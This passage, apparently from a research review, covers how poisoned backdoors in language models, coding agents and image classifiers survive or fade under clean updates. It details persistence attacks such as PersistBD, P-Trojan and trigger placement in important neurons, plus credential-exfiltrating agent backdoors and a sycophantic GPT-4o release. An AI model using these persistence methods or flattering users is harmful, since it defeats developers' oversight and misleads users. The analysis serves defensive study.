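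Teacher records make checking an update harder than checking a fixed dataset. A developer who has examined last month's records knows little about this month's, because website owners can change their pages at any time.

### Harmless data that weakens safeguards

An update can also make a model less safe without any attacker. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned chat models on ordinary instruction data and sent them harmful requests. After fine-tuning on the Alpaca dataset, the share of requests that received a fully harmful answer rose from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2-7b-Chat and from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) still lists the problem as a threat.

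Newer models have the same weakness. In the 2025 tests by Gloaguen and colleagues, a Llama model that nobody had tampered with complied with harmful requests far more often after harmless fine-tuning. Both studies fine-tuned each model once, so they do not show whether the damage would build up over a series of updates. It could build up in a model that its developer keeps fine-tuning, but it need not in a model like GPT-4o, whose major updates each start again from the base model.

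Refusals probably weaken for the same reason that some backdoors fade. A refusal is a response to an unusual kind of input, and an ordinary dataset may contain few or no examples of it. Updates strong enough to erase an attacker's hidden behaviour may therefore also erase behaviour the developer wants to keep.

The main defence proposed by Li and colleagues removed backdoors from image classifiers by letting the learning rate rise very high during each update. Qi and colleagues complicate this proposal, because they found that higher learning rates did more damage to a chat model's refusals. The image classifiers stayed accurate under the schedule because the clean images trained them on the same task that the accuracy test measured. They had no separate safeguards to lose, so the experiment could not test for this kind of damage.

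Developers have an advantage over attackers here because they know which behaviour they want to keep. They can replay examples of refusals during every update, while an attacker who can act only once cannot replay the backdoor. When Qi and colleagues mixed refusal examples into the fine-tuning data, the models lost less of their safety training but were still less safe than before.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

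The best-known case of an update going wrong by accident is a version of GPT-4o that flattered users, agreed with them too readily and encouraged their doubts, anger or rash plans. OpenAI finished releasing this sycophantic version on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later.

OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately. One was an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. People sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a good one, so training on their ratings can push a model towards flattery.

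The new version did well on OpenAI's automatic tests, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy. The company trusted the positive results over the testers' impressions, a decision it later called wrong. It has since said that problems with a model's behaviour can block a release even when the metrics are good.

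OpenAI could undo the damage quickly because it still had the previous version. It first changed the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives with every conversation, then spent about a day restoring the old model. This remedy only works if somebody notices the problem. The sycophancy appeared in ordinary conversations with huge numbers of people, and users complained within days. Ordinary users would not notice a backdoor, so it could persist through many more versions.

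The case is good evidence that even a well-resourced developer can miss a change in behaviour that it did not think to measure. It does not show that updates usually make models worse, since this was one of several major updates to GPT-4o.

### What two versions reveal about the new data

The remaining risk is to the people whose data go into an update. If an outsider can query a model before and after the update, any difference in its answers must come from the new training and can reveal information about the data.

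*Analyzing Information Leakage of Updates to Natural Language Models* (Zanella-Béguelin, Wutschitz and colleagues, 2020) compares a language model before and after an update. A language model gives each possible next word a probability based on the words before it. To calculate what they called the differential score of a phrase, the researchers subtracted the old version's probability for each word from the new version's and added up the differences.

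Suppose a company updates a model on internal emails, one of which contains a confidential three-word project name. The old version gives the three words probabilities of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.05, and the new one gives them 0.40, 0.70 and 0.85. Subtracting the old total from the new one gives a score of 1.95 − 0.08 = 1.87, out of a maximum of 3. A common phrase may have high probabilities in both versions, so its score will be close to zero. Someone who searches for high scores will therefore find phrases that the update introduced. With only the new version, they would have to pick those phrases out from everything else that the model makes likely.

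The method works best when the outsider can see the model's probabilities, which is always possible if the weights are published. When a company fine-tunes an open model and publishes the result, everyone can also get the "before" version. An outsider learns less from a chatbot that returns only text.

Salem, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2020) found a similar leak in classifiers. In *Updates-Leak*, the attacker sends the same inputs to a classifier before and after an update and records how its scores change. The attacker then feeds these changes into a separate network, already trained on simulated updates, to infer the labels of the new examples and even reconstruct approximate images. However, these updates contained only one to 100 examples, and each example has less influence on the scores when an update contains millions.

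Later work looked at whether an attacker can tell if a particular person's record was in the training data. Jagielski, Wu and colleagues (2023) found in *How to Combine Membership-Inference Attacks on Multiple Updated Models* that access to several versions of a model gave the attacker a significant advantage over access to one. The risk was higher when the data shifted abruptly between versions than when they drifted gradually. Large drift made backdoors fade faster in the experiments by Li and colleagues, so a change in the data that weakens a backdoor can also help an attacker identify whose records were used.

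Developers can limit the leak with differential privacy, a training method that caps the influence of each example and adds random noise. This usually reduces accuracy somewhat. It may also make poisoning less effective, because poisoning relies on a small number of examples having a large effect, but an attacker can compensate by supplying more poisoned examples.

### The cost of not updating

A model that is never updated avoids any risks that updates carry, but it can lose accuracy as its inputs change. In a simulation, Li and colleagues took classifiers that had never received an update and tested them on images that had drifted 15 times. Accuracy fell from 99% to 46% on MNIST and from 92% to 74% on CIFAR10, while classifiers that received regular updates stayed at about their original accuracy.

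The size of these losses depends on how the researchers designed the drift. After 15 steps, the MNIST digits had turned by 60°, a rotation that few real cameras would produce. But Kamol and colleagues tested malware filters on real apps, and those filters also did much worse on newer apps. Lost accuracy is itself a security problem for a filter, because an outdated filter lets through new malware from anyone, not just from an attacker who knows a backdoor's trigger.

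A developer who stops updating also leaves known flaws in place. When someone finds a way around a chatbot's refusals, the developer can block some attempts with an external filter, but the model itself remains just as vulnerable.

Updating less often is a possible compromise, but how much it lowers the risk depends on whether the risk comes from the number of updates or the amount of new data. If each update has a 1% chance of being poisoned regardless of its size, moving from monthly to quarterly updates reduces the chance of at least one poisoned update in a year from 11.4% to 3.9%. But a quarterly update usually includes three months of new data. If the risk grows with the amount of data, each quarterly update has about a 3% chance of being poisoned, and the yearly chance is 11.5%, about the same as with monthly updates.

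For poisoned data, the second calculation is probably more realistic. Longer intervals still help if the developer uses the extra time to examine the data and test the new version. A product on Cursor's five-hour cycle would be updated about 1,750 times a year, so nearly all the checking has to be automatic. But accidental changes, such as sycophancy or weaker refusals, can arise in any training run, so fewer runs mean fewer chances to miss one.

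## What decides whether a clean update erases a backdoor?

Clean training has erased some backdoors in a single update and left others working on almost every triggered input. The experiments used different models, planted behaviours and training methods, so their results may conflict less than they appear to. It helps to start by calculating what one small step of clean training does to a backdoor.

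### The effect of one clean step

The calculation uses the backdoor's loss, which is the training error on triggered inputs when the planted response counts as the right answer. If the model gives that response with probability p, the loss is −log p, so a strong backdoor has a loss close to zero. Let b be the gradient of the backdoor's loss, c the gradient of the loss on clean data, and η the learning rate. A clean step changes the weights by −ηc. Zhan and colleagues show that, for a small step,

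new backdoor loss ≈ old backdoor loss − η × (b · c)

The dot product b · c multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds up the results. The step that improves the clean task also strengthens the backdoor if the dot product is positive, and weakens it if the dot product is negative.

Suppose a model with two weights has a backdoor loss of 0.50, so the planted response has a probability of about 61%. The gradient of the backdoor loss, b, is (2, 1). The model then takes one training step on data without the trigger, at a learning rate of 0.01. If the gradient of the clean loss, c, is (1, 1), the dot product of b and c is 2 + 1 = 3, so the backdoor loss falls by 0.03 to 0.47 and the probability rises to 62.5%. If c is (−2, 1), the dot product is −4 + 1 = −3, so the backdoor loss rises to 0.53 and the probability falls to 59%.

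The estimate fails over a long training run. It predicts that repeating the first step 3,000 times would lower the loss by 90, but the loss started at 0.50 and cannot go below zero. The formula treats both gradients as fixed, although they change as the weights move. It also ignores curvature, which matters because a well-trained backdoor is near a minimum of its own loss, where b is almost zero and a large enough move in most directions raises the loss. A backdoor can therefore start with a positive dot product and still fade.

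### Coding agents with 3, 7 and 30 billion weights

Zhan and colleagues tested how far this account explains whether backdoors survive in practice. They planted a backdoor in three Qwen coding models using 2,345 pairs of examples. Each pair showed the same coding session with and without the trigger, which was a comment in the code. The models learned to send a file of credentials to the attacker when the trigger was present, and all three then did so on 100% of triggered test inputs.

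A simulated developer then gave each model 3,000 steps of supervised fine-tuning on 5,000 successful coding sessions, followed by 150 steps of reinforcement learning with rewards for fixing software bugs. The attacker's training data came from different coding tasks.

The researchers repeated the experiment with models that the attacker had prepared using PersistBD, which trains an existing backdoor to withstand later clean training. The table gives the attack success rates.

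| Model | Prepared with PersistBD | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | No | 8% | 7% |
| 3 billion | Yes | 21% | 22% |
| 7 billion | No | 20% | 20% |
| 7 billion | Yes | 74% | 76% |
| 30 billion | No | 7% | 8% |
| 30 billion | Yes | 37% | 36% |

Supervised fine-tuning caused nearly all the damage to the backdoors. Each rate was measured on 100 test inputs, so the changes of one or two percentage points during reinforcement learning are too small to interpret.

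The reinforcement learning also used a learning rate at least 100 times lower and one-twentieth as many steps as the fine-tuning. Its failure to remove the backdoors is therefore weak evidence that reinforcement learning in general preserves them.

In a second test, the researchers put the trigger at the earliest possible point in the session. Reinforcement learning then raised the success rate from 6% to 12% in the unprepared 30-billion-parameter model and from 34% to 42% in the prepared 7-billion-parameter model. An earlier version of the experiment, in which the attacker's and developer's data partly overlapped, showed a larger rise, from 51% to 70%. Zhan and colleagues do not know what causes these increases or whether they would happen again.

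PersistBD did not make the final agents worse at ordinary coding than agents with an unprepared backdoor. But planting the backdoor had already damaged the largest model, which solved 6.7% of 300 benchmark tasks, down from 33.7%. A developer who compared it with the original would have good reason to reject it. Testing could also expose the prepared 7-billion-parameter model before the developer trained it, because it sent out the credentials on 5% of inputs without the trigger.

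### Strength and compatibility

The formula suggests two things that could help a backdoor survive. One is a low loss at the start, which Zhan and colleagues measure as strength:

strength = −log(backdoor loss)

(They add a tiny constant to the loss to avoid taking the logarithm of zero.) The other is gradient compatibility, which measures how far the weight changes that improve the clean task also strengthen the backdoor:

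compatibility = (b · c) / length of b

In the two-weight example, b is about 2.24 long, so the compatibility is +1.34 in the first case and −1.34 in the second.

Backdoors with the same success rate can differ in strength. The unprepared 7-billion-parameter model had a strength of 10.9, which corresponds to a loss of about 0.00002. PersistBD raised the strength to 14.3, which corresponds to a loss about 30 times lower. A simple case suggests why this difference matters. If a model chooses between two one-word responses, the strength roughly equals the planted response's lead over the other in the model's internal scores. The choice changes only when that lead falls to zero, so clean training has to reduce the lead by more when the backdoor is stronger.

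To study the two factors separately, the researchers trained two LoRA adapters for the same backdoored model. One increased strength, and the other increased compatibility while holding strength roughly steady. They made many versions of the model by adding different amounts of each adapter, then gave every version the same clean fine-tuning.

Among versions with compatibility close to zero, the weakest backdoors kept a 23% success rate and the strongest kept up to 95%. Among versions of similar strength, survival generally rose with compatibility, though not at every point. The adapters did not completely separate the factors, so these comparisons do not show exactly how much each contributes. The researchers also measured compatibility on the data the developer later used, which a real attacker would not have.

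PersistBD pursues both aims together. It uses the attacker's own examples to estimate the direction of clean training, and also trains on them to keep the model's ordinary behaviour intact. In all three models, it increased strength and changed compatibility from negative to positive. According to the formula, clean training should then have strengthened the backdoors at first, but after the full 3,000 steps their success rates were between 21% and 74%.

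Strength and compatibility also did not predict which model would keep its backdoor best. After preparation, the 30-billion-parameter model had the highest strength (16.1) and the highest compatibility (+0.024), but its backdoor survived on 37% of inputs, half the rate of the 7-billion-parameter model. The two measurements may be useful for comparing versions of one model but not for comparing different models.

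Zhan and colleagues also removed parts of PersistBD to see which ones mattered. Without the part that increases strength, the 7-billion-parameter model had a slightly positive compatibility but a strength of only 5.5, and the backdoor's success rate fell to 5%. The unprepared backdoor succeeded 20% of the time despite its negative compatibility, because it was much stronger.

Removing the part that increases compatibility made the model send out the credentials on 99% of inputs without the trigger. Clean training then eliminated this behaviour within one pass through the data, which is unsurprising because clean examples directly correct a fault that appears on clean inputs. The test therefore cannot show how much compatibility matters for a backdoor that stays hidden.

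### Choosing a trigger that clean training reinforces

PersistBD keeps the trigger fixed and changes the model, whereas P-Trojan, introduced in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, chooses a trigger that suits the clean task. The attacker searches for a short sequence of tokens that makes the gradients of the backdoor and the clean task point in similar directions, then plants the backdoor with that sequence as the trigger. To save computation, the search compares gradients with respect to the outputs of the model's last layer instead of all its weights.

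The researchers tested P-Trojan on small models that label film reviews as positive or negative. The planted behaviour was a refusal to answer. They measured similarity as the cosine of the angle between the gradients, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for directions at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. These are the results for the smallest model, with half a billion weights, after fine-tuning on clean reviews:

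| Trigger | Gradient similarity | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rare tokens | 0.20 | 100% | 70% |
| P-Trojan | 0.60 | 100% | 100% |

The figures fit the idea that similar gradients protect a backdoor, but the sign of the similarity at the start is not enough to tell whether a backdoor will survive. The ordinary backdoor started with a positive similarity of 0.20, so the first clean step should have strengthened it slightly, but it lost 30 percentage points.

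The study's own mathematics helps explain this. It gives an upper limit on how much an update can increase the backdoor's loss. With the constants set to 1, the limit is

Δ²/2 − sΔ

where Δ is the distance the update moves the weights and s is the similarity. The limit guarantees that the loss will not rise only if Δ is at most 2s, which is 0.4 for a similarity of 0.20 and 1.2 for 0.60. Higher similarity allows a larger update, but any fixed similarity stops giving protection once the weights move far enough. The proof also treats the whole update as one step along the clean gradient, so it does not cover a real training run.

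Two triggers are too few to establish a relationship between similarity and survival, and the optimised trigger might have been easier to learn. The researchers partly addressed this by testing a third trigger, optimised only to make the backdoor work well. It also started with a 100% success rate in every model. After clean fine-tuning, the rate was 91% in the smallest model, 77% in LLaMA3.2-1B and 4% in Qwen2.5-1.5B, while P-Trojan stayed at 100% in all three. This is better evidence that similar gradients help, although the researchers do not report the strength of either backdoor.

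A fourth method, which edits the weights directly, seems to contradict the importance of initial strength, but its stable success rate may have had little to do with a backdoor. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the rate was only 53% before clean fine-tuning and 54% after, while the ordinary backdoor's rate fell from 46% to zero. The editing method may have used one of the two review labels as its planted response. A clean model would give that label to about half the reviews, and the study reports no control that would rule out this explanation.

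The attacker in these tests had considerable control, since 40% of the examples used to plant the backdoor were poisoned. P-Trojan also helped less with coding agents. Zhan and colleagues adapted it to their 7-billion-parameter model and tested it on the earlier, overlapping data. After supervised fine-tuning, 52% of attacks still worked, compared with 40% for the ordinary trigger. With PersistBD, 80% of attacks worked using the ordinary trigger and 100% using the P-Trojan trigger. They have not repeated this comparison with fully separate data.

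### Equally successful backdoors that fade at different speeds

How an attacker plants a backdoor can affect whether it survives, even when the trigger and the planted behaviour stay the same. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* tested this with Pythia-6.9B, an open model. The researchers resumed its pre-training from a saved checkpoint and planted a backdoor that made it switch from English to German.

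Researchers varied how many examples in a poisoned batch contained the trigger and how often such batches appeared. They switched to clean data only once the trigger worked almost every time. The success rates then fell at different speeds over at least 1,700 further training steps. One backdoor began to weaken sooner than another but was working more often after about 3,000 steps. No single measurement at the start of clean training, whether a success rate or a strength score, could have predicted both the earlier decline and the higher success rate later.

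The researchers compared only three ways of mixing the data and drew no conclusion about which makes a backdoor last longest. In a separate test, they planted the backdoor near the end of pre-training with five poisoned batches. Its success rate then fell roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of clean training steps. This means it fell about as much between steps 100 and 1,000 as between steps 10 and 100, so a backdoor can fade quickly at first and still take a very long time to disappear.

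Zhan and colleagues saw a similar slowdown. When they trained the unprepared 7-billion-parameter model for another 3,100 steps on the same 5,000 coding sessions, the backdoor's success rate fell only from 20% to 17%. By then the model had been through those sessions almost ten times. A further 800 steps on them brought the rate to 16%, but 3,100 steps on 4,871 new sessions brought it to 2%.

Extra passes through the same data also did little in the image experiments of Li and colleagues, probably because a model that already fits its data produces small gradients. However, the new sessions were all failed attempts at coding tasks, whereas the old ones were successful, and the model trained on the new sessions for longer. The coding experiment therefore cannot show how much of the drop was due to the data being new.

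### Agents that kept their backdoors

Boisvert and colleagues found that backdoors persist much more in agents that use software tools. In their customer-service experiment, they fine-tuned backdoored Qwen models with 3 and 7 billion weights on 1,000, 2,000 or 5,000 clean examples, and the attack success rate stayed above 90%. In the website experiment, the clean data were the dataset the attacker had poisoned, with every poisoned example removed, and the success rate was still 100%.

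Three passes of reinforcement learning on 200 clean customer-service tasks raised a 7-billion-parameter model's task completion rate from 35.4% to 45.3%. The attack success rate barely changed, going from 99.7% to 99.6%.

Part of the gap between these results and the 20% in the coding experiment may come from how the researchers counted successes. Zhan and colleagues let the agent respond once to each triggered input. Boisvert and colleagues let it work through a whole task and counted a success if it leaked the data at any point. If an agent encountered the trigger ten times during a task and had an independent 20% chance of responding each time, it would leak the data in 89% of tasks. Boisvert and colleagues do not say how often their agents encountered the trigger, so we don't know how much of the gap this explains. The backdoors may also have differed in strength, which Boisvert and colleagues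 did not measure.

### Whether the clean data oppose the planted behaviour

Clean data may erase a backdoor when they cover the behaviour the attacker planted, which could explain the conflicting results. For example, preference training for refusals removed the harmful-request backdoor in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* but left the malicious-command backdoor of Hu and colleagues intact.

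Clean data that covers the same kind of task as the backdoor is evidently not enough to erase it. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, the clean data taught the agent to use a command line, the same skill the backdoor exploited. In Boisvert and colleagues' website experiment, the clean data came from the same source as the poison. In *Simulate and Eliminate* (2024), fine-tuning backdoored language models on clean data from the same source as the poison also did not help remove the backdoors.

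In the formula for one clean step, c is close to zero where the model makes no errors on clean inputs, so clean training has a large effect only where the model does make errors. This suggests a narrower condition for erasing a backdoor. Clean data should work best if the model shows something like the planted behaviour even without the trigger, because training then has something to correct. This is an inference from the results, and no experiment has tested it directly. The table compares the inference with several of those results.

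| Study | Planted behaviour | Did clean training correct similar behaviour without the trigger? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Answering harmful requests | Yes | No consistent effect left |
| Zhang and colleagues | Producing gibberish | No | Survived |
| *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* | Answering in German | Yes | Sharply reduced |
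| Hu and colleagues | Running a malicious command | No | Survived |
| Boisvert and colleagues | Sending out user data | No | Survived |

A language model normally answers a German question in German, so every example that trains it to answer in English corrects it. This may be why about 100 such examples were enough to weaken the German-language backdoor in GPT-3.5-turbo. In another experiment from the same study, the researchers trained a model to comply with harmful requests at the start of fine-tuning, then continued with ordinary, harmless instructions. That backdoor disappeared, but only after about 100,000 examples. The models and planted behaviours differed, so the thousandfold gap is only a rough sign of how much the content of clean data can matter.

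Zhang and colleagues' results allow a closer comparison, because the models went through the same clean training whichever behaviour the attacker had planted. A model fresh from pre-training will often answer harmful requests, so safety training has plenty to correct, but it does not produce gibberish without the trigger. The backdoor that made models answer harmful requests may have failed for another reason, though. The researchers suggest that their models may have been too weak to learn such a complex behaviour, in which case safety training had less of a backdoor to erase.

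*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* fits this explanation less well, because its models had already learned to refuse harmful requests without the trigger. Direct preference optimisation may still have weakened the backdoor because it starts by widening the gap in probability between the better and worse answers in every pair, even when the model already prefers the better one. That does not explain why clean reinforcement learning with PPO also weakened the backdoor.

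Some results go against this explanation. *AdvBDGen* (2024) planted backdoors designed to survive safety training, and they persisted through several rounds of it. The clean data came from the same public collection of helpful and harmless answers that *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* used, so the collection alone cannot explain the difference. The trigger might explain it, because the trigger in *AdvBDGen* takes a different form for each prompt. This kind of backdoor was harder to remove than one with a fixed trigger, even when the defender had found many of the trigger's forms.

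Clean data can also weaken a backdoor without correcting any behaviour similar to it. Zhan and colleagues' coding agents did not send out credentials in normal sessions, yet ordinary fine-tuning reduced the backdoor's success rate from 100% to 20% or less. In the Llama replication of *Sleeper Agents*, training on pirate-style answers suppressed the hostile sentence, while ordinary safety data often failed to. Both kinds of training changed the models' normal responses considerably, so they probably weakened the backdoors as a side effect of large changes to weights that the backdoors shared with other behaviour.

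*Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (2026) gives more direct evidence that the choice of data matters. It compares three sets of 500 safety examples on a model trained to misbehave. One set, written by Claude Opus 4.6, paired questions about everyday legal, medical and personal problems with careful answers. It suppressed the misbehaviour better than the other two, which were sampled from widely used safety datasets. The researchers could not aim the examples at a trigger, because no identifiable feature of the input caused the misbehaviour.

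A backdoor is much easier to erase if the developer knows the trigger. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* describes fine-tuning the model on triggered inputs paired with normal answers, so that every example trains directly against the backdoor. A related method from the same work imitates an unknown trigger, and it greatly reduced the success of a *Sleeper Agents*-style backdoor that conventional safety training had failed to remove.

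Some planted behaviours may be hard to train away because they resemble behaviour the developer wants to keep. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) found that backdoors that make a model refuse harmless requests were harder to suppress than others, and suggests that these backdoors use the same internal mechanisms as legitimate refusals. The study tested interventions on a model's internal activity, not routine updates, but the same overlap could protect such a backdoor during safety training, which strengthens refusals.

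### Whether larger models keep backdoors better

Hu and colleagues found that the success rate of backdoors after clean training rose steeply with model size, but Zhan and colleagues found no such trend. After supervised fine-tuning, Zhan's unprepared backdoors still worked on 8% of inputs in a model with 3 billion weights, 20% at 7 billion and 7% at 30 billion.

The two experiments measured different things. Zhan and colleagues started with backdoors that worked on every triggered input, so their final rates mostly reflect how well the backdoors survived clean training. Hu and colleagues' final rates also depend on how well each model learned the backdoor during pre-training, and a larger model may simply have learned the rare link between trigger and command better. Boisvert and colleagues saw a similar effect when they used the same amount of poison to plant a backdoor in models of several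 sizes. Before any clean training, the backdoor worked in 47% of tasks in the model with 3 billion weights and in over 99% in those with 7, 14 and 32 billion.

The lack of a trend in the coding experiment is not strong evidence either. The 30-billion model belongs to a newer Qwen family and uses only about 3 billion of its weights for each token, so it differs from the other two in more than size. The order of the two smaller models also changed with the data. In the earlier version of the experiment, the unprepared backdoor still worked after fine-tuning on 49% of inputs in the 3-billion model and 40% in the 7-billion one, the reverse of their order in the later version.

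A fair test of the effect of model size would compare models from one family whose backdoors are equally strong before the clean update, since backdoors with equal success rates can differ greatly in strength. The unprepared coding models came fairly close, with strengths of 9.5, 10.9 and 10.0 in order of size. The 30-billion-parameter model's backdoor started slightly stronger than the 3-billion-parameter model's but survived no better.

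## How does the way a model is updated change what survives?

Many developers update models in ways that limit forgetting, so that the models keep their old skills. But a network stores a backdoor in its weights much as it stores a skill, so a method that protects skills may also protect backdoors. *Attack on Prompt*, a study of image models that learn new tasks through small trainable prompts, warns that these models' resistance to forgetting may also preserve what an attacker has trained into them.

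In the image experiments where backdoors faded, Li and colleagues updated the models by plain fine-tuning, which does nothing in particular to keep old skills. They left other ways of updating to future work.

### Methods against forgetting

Researchers in continual learning train a network on one task after another and measure how well it still does the earlier ones. Many of their methods add a penalty to the training error. The best known, elastic weight consolidation (EWC), estimates how important each weight is to the old task from how strongly the error reacts when that weight changes. On the next task, training then minimises

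error on the new task + λ × sum of (importance of each weight × its change squared)

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose λ is 1 and two weights have importances of 10 and 0.1. Changing each by 0.5 adds 2.5 to the total for the first weight and 0.025 for the second, so training mostly changes the second. A related method, learning without forgetting (LwF), penalises changes in the model's answers instead. It trains the new version to give the same answers for the old tasks as the previous version gave.

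The effect of elastic weight consolidation (EWC) on a backdoor should depend on the data used to estimate which weights are important. If the data include triggered examples, the weights behind the backdoor count as important, and EWC's penalty on changing important weights protects them. If the data are clean, the penalty protects the backdoor only where the backdoor and the model's ordinary skills share weights.

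Replay has a similar weakness. A random sample of 1,000 examples from an archive with 2% poison contains about 20 poisoned ones, and replaying them trains the backdoor again. Even replaying only clean examples can help preserve a backdoor that depends on the same weights as the old skill. A developer can also freeze part of the network. This preserves everything in the frozen weights, including any part of a backdoor stored there, though the other layers may stop using it.

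Pham, Ta and colleagues tested the EWC penalty directly in *Flatness-aware Sequential Learning Generates Resilient Backdoors* (2024). They planted a BadNets backdoor in a CIFAR10 classifier, then trained the classifier further on clean images at a learning rate of 0.01. Plain training cut the attack success rate from 100% to 7%. The same training with EWC left it at 82% and reduced accuracy on ordinary images from 90% to 85%. This probably overstates how well EWC would preserve a backdoor when a developer applies it, because the researchers were acting as the attacker and could include the poisoned images when estimating each weight's importance.

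To prepare a backdoor before release, the attacker first looks for a flat region, where small changes to the weights hardly raise the error. The attacker then simulates the customer's fine-tuning by training on clean images in small steps, with or without a method to reduce forgetting. The table shows how often the backdoor worked after the customer's own fine-tuning.

| Attacker's preparation | Attack success rate |
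|---|---|
| None | 1.8% |
| Flat region only | 3.1% |
| Rehearsal only | 23.2% |
| Rehearsal with EWC | 40.5% |
| Flat region and rehearsal | 100% |
| Flat region and rehearsal with EWC | 100% |

EWC helped the attacker who had not searched for a flat region, but made no measurable difference to the attacker who had. The full preparation was less effective on larger photographs, where the backdoor worked 70% to 77% of the time after the same fine-tuning, compared with about 10% for an ordinary backdoor.

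### Backdoors across a sequence of tasks

In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Continual Learning*, Guo, Kumar and Tourani (2025) examined what happens when the developer is the one using these methods. They split the ten classes of CIFAR10 into five tasks of two classes each, trained a classifier on the tasks in turn and planted backdoors during the first task. With LwF, three ordinary backdoors, including BadNets, failed after two or three new tasks. For a picture of a dog, maps of which parts influenced the model's answer showed a shift from the trigger to the dog.

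"Failed" may be too strong a word, because the three backdoors had average success rates of 73% to 75% over the five tasks. A backdoor with a 75% average must have worked on at least 37% of triggered images, on average, during the last two tasks, even if it had worked every time during the first three.

The researchers also measured how much the weights changed in a small network trained on handwritten digits. On their scale, the average change between tasks was 5.46 for methods that penalise or restrict changes and 9.21 for replay, so one might expect replay to erase backdoors faster.

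However, some weights change less than others. In a larger network trained with replay, the 200 neurons most important to the first task changed by an average of 0.05 during the later tasks, compared with 0.36 for 200 random neurons. (The appendix gives 0.30 and 0.90 for what appears to be the same comparison, so the size of the gap is uncertain.) Replay does not penalise changes to important neurons, so something else must have kept them stable. Guo and colleagues found that the tasks used largely separate sets of neurons, overlapping by at most 6.4%.

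They based two attacks on these findings. In the "latent" attack, the attacker controls the training for one task, finds the neurons most important to it and plants the backdoor there. The developer then trains the model cleanly on every later task. In the "blind" attack, the attacker tampers with the code that calculates the training error but never sees the data, and the developer unknowingly runs that code for every task.

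Guo and colleagues tested both attacks against six update methods, four based on penalties or restrictions and two on replay, using three image datasets and two networks. Success rates ranged from 82% to 95% for the latent attack and 85% to 99% for the blind one. The blind attack's success rates are weak evidence of survival, because the tampered code can train the backdoor into the model again at each update.

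The latent attack does test whether a backdoor survives updates, and it worked about equally well against both groups of methods. With the larger network, its average success rate was 90.8% against penalties and restrictions and 89.4% against replay. But the attacker had used 70% of the most important neurons in the first case and 90% in the second, to make up for the greater changes under replay. The similar success rates therefore don't show that those changes are harmless to a backdoor. The attacker also has to know in advance which kind of method the developer will use.

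The location of the backdoor clearly mattered. When the researchers planted it in random neurons instead of important ones, it failed from the second task onwards. Even in important neurons, it may fade slowly. In a text classifier that learned ten tasks, the latent attack's success rate averaged 93.4% and was lowest, at 85%, on the last task.

In one respect, these sequences favour the attacker more than routine updates do, because each new task brought new classes, which the network could learn with other neurons. A malware filter keeps doing the same job on newer apps, so an update probably changes the neurons that were important before.

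*Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Class-Incremental Learning via Structural Invariant Anchoring* (2026) found that important neurons do not always remain stable, even in sequences with new classes. In class-incremental learning, the model must choose among all the classes it has learned so far without knowing which task an input belongs to. Existing backdoors weakened substantially in this setting. Knowledge in the early layers lasted, and the paper introduces an attack, PBTO, that uses those layers. The attacker trains a stand-in model on substitute tasks, saves its successive versions and searches for one trigger that works on all of them. PBTO kept a high success rate to the end on every benchmark. A trigger found this way may succeed partly because it fools classifiers in general, as the faint patterns of Zhu and colleagues did.

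### Replay and freezing in a language model

*Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* compares three ways to update a model attacked with P-Trojan, which chooses a trigger to suit the clean task. The model has 1.5 billion weights, and its backdoor had already survived fine-tuning on clean film reviews when it was taught mathematics and programming. The table gives the attack's success rate and the model's accuracy on each task afterwards.

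| Update method | Attack success rate | Film reviews | Mathematics | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All weights | 67% | 80.8% | 46.0% | 45.8% |
| All weights, with replayed reviews | 100% | 87.8% | 41.0% | 46.2% |
| Part of the network frozen | 100% | 95.0% | 58.2% | 9.8% |

Plain fine-tuning weakened the old skill and the backdoor together. Replay preserved more of both, even though the replayed reviews contained no triggers. Freezing kept both intact but left the model almost unable to learn programming.

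This is the clearest example of the conflict in a language model, but Zhan and colleagues designed the attack to produce it. P-Trojan picks a trigger with what they call high gradient compatibility, so replaying reviews also trains the backdoor.

Other backdoors faded despite replay. The researchers repeated the update with a trigger optimised only to make the backdoor work well. As the models learned mathematics and programming with replayed reviews, the backdoor's success rate fell from 91% to 15% in the smallest model and from 77% to 29% in LLaMA3.2-1B. These backdoors might have faded even faster without replay, but the study does not include that comparison.

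### Small updates or large ones

A developer can limit how much new poison a model learns during an update by making fewer passes through the data or lowering the learning rate. *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023) found that a 3-billion-weight model learned poisoned examples more slowly than ordinary ones, because they were unlike the rest of the data. Stopping after two passes instead of ten lowered the attack's success from 92.8% to 21.4%, and accuracy dropped by 4.5%. Keeping all ten passes but cutting the learning rate to a tenth lowered the attack's success to 29.9%, and accuracy dropped by 8.0%.

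Gentle updates are also worse at removing an existing backdoor, as Li and colleagues found when they varied the learning rate. The choice between gentle and stronger updates therefore depends on whether the developer has more reason to distrust the current weights or the new data.

Neither result shows whether a developer should train on a year's data in twelve monthly updates or all at once. Survivability is measured in updates, so a backdoor that survives three updates would last about 15 hours in a product on Cursor's cycle and three months in one updated monthly. But a five-hour update contains far less new data than a monthly one and probably weakens the backdoor less. A fair test would use the same data in the same order and vary only how the data is divided into updates. No such experiment seems to have been published. The total computation would be similar either way, but more frequent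 updates mean more versions to test, while less frequent ones leave users with an outdated model for longer.

### The latest version or an older one

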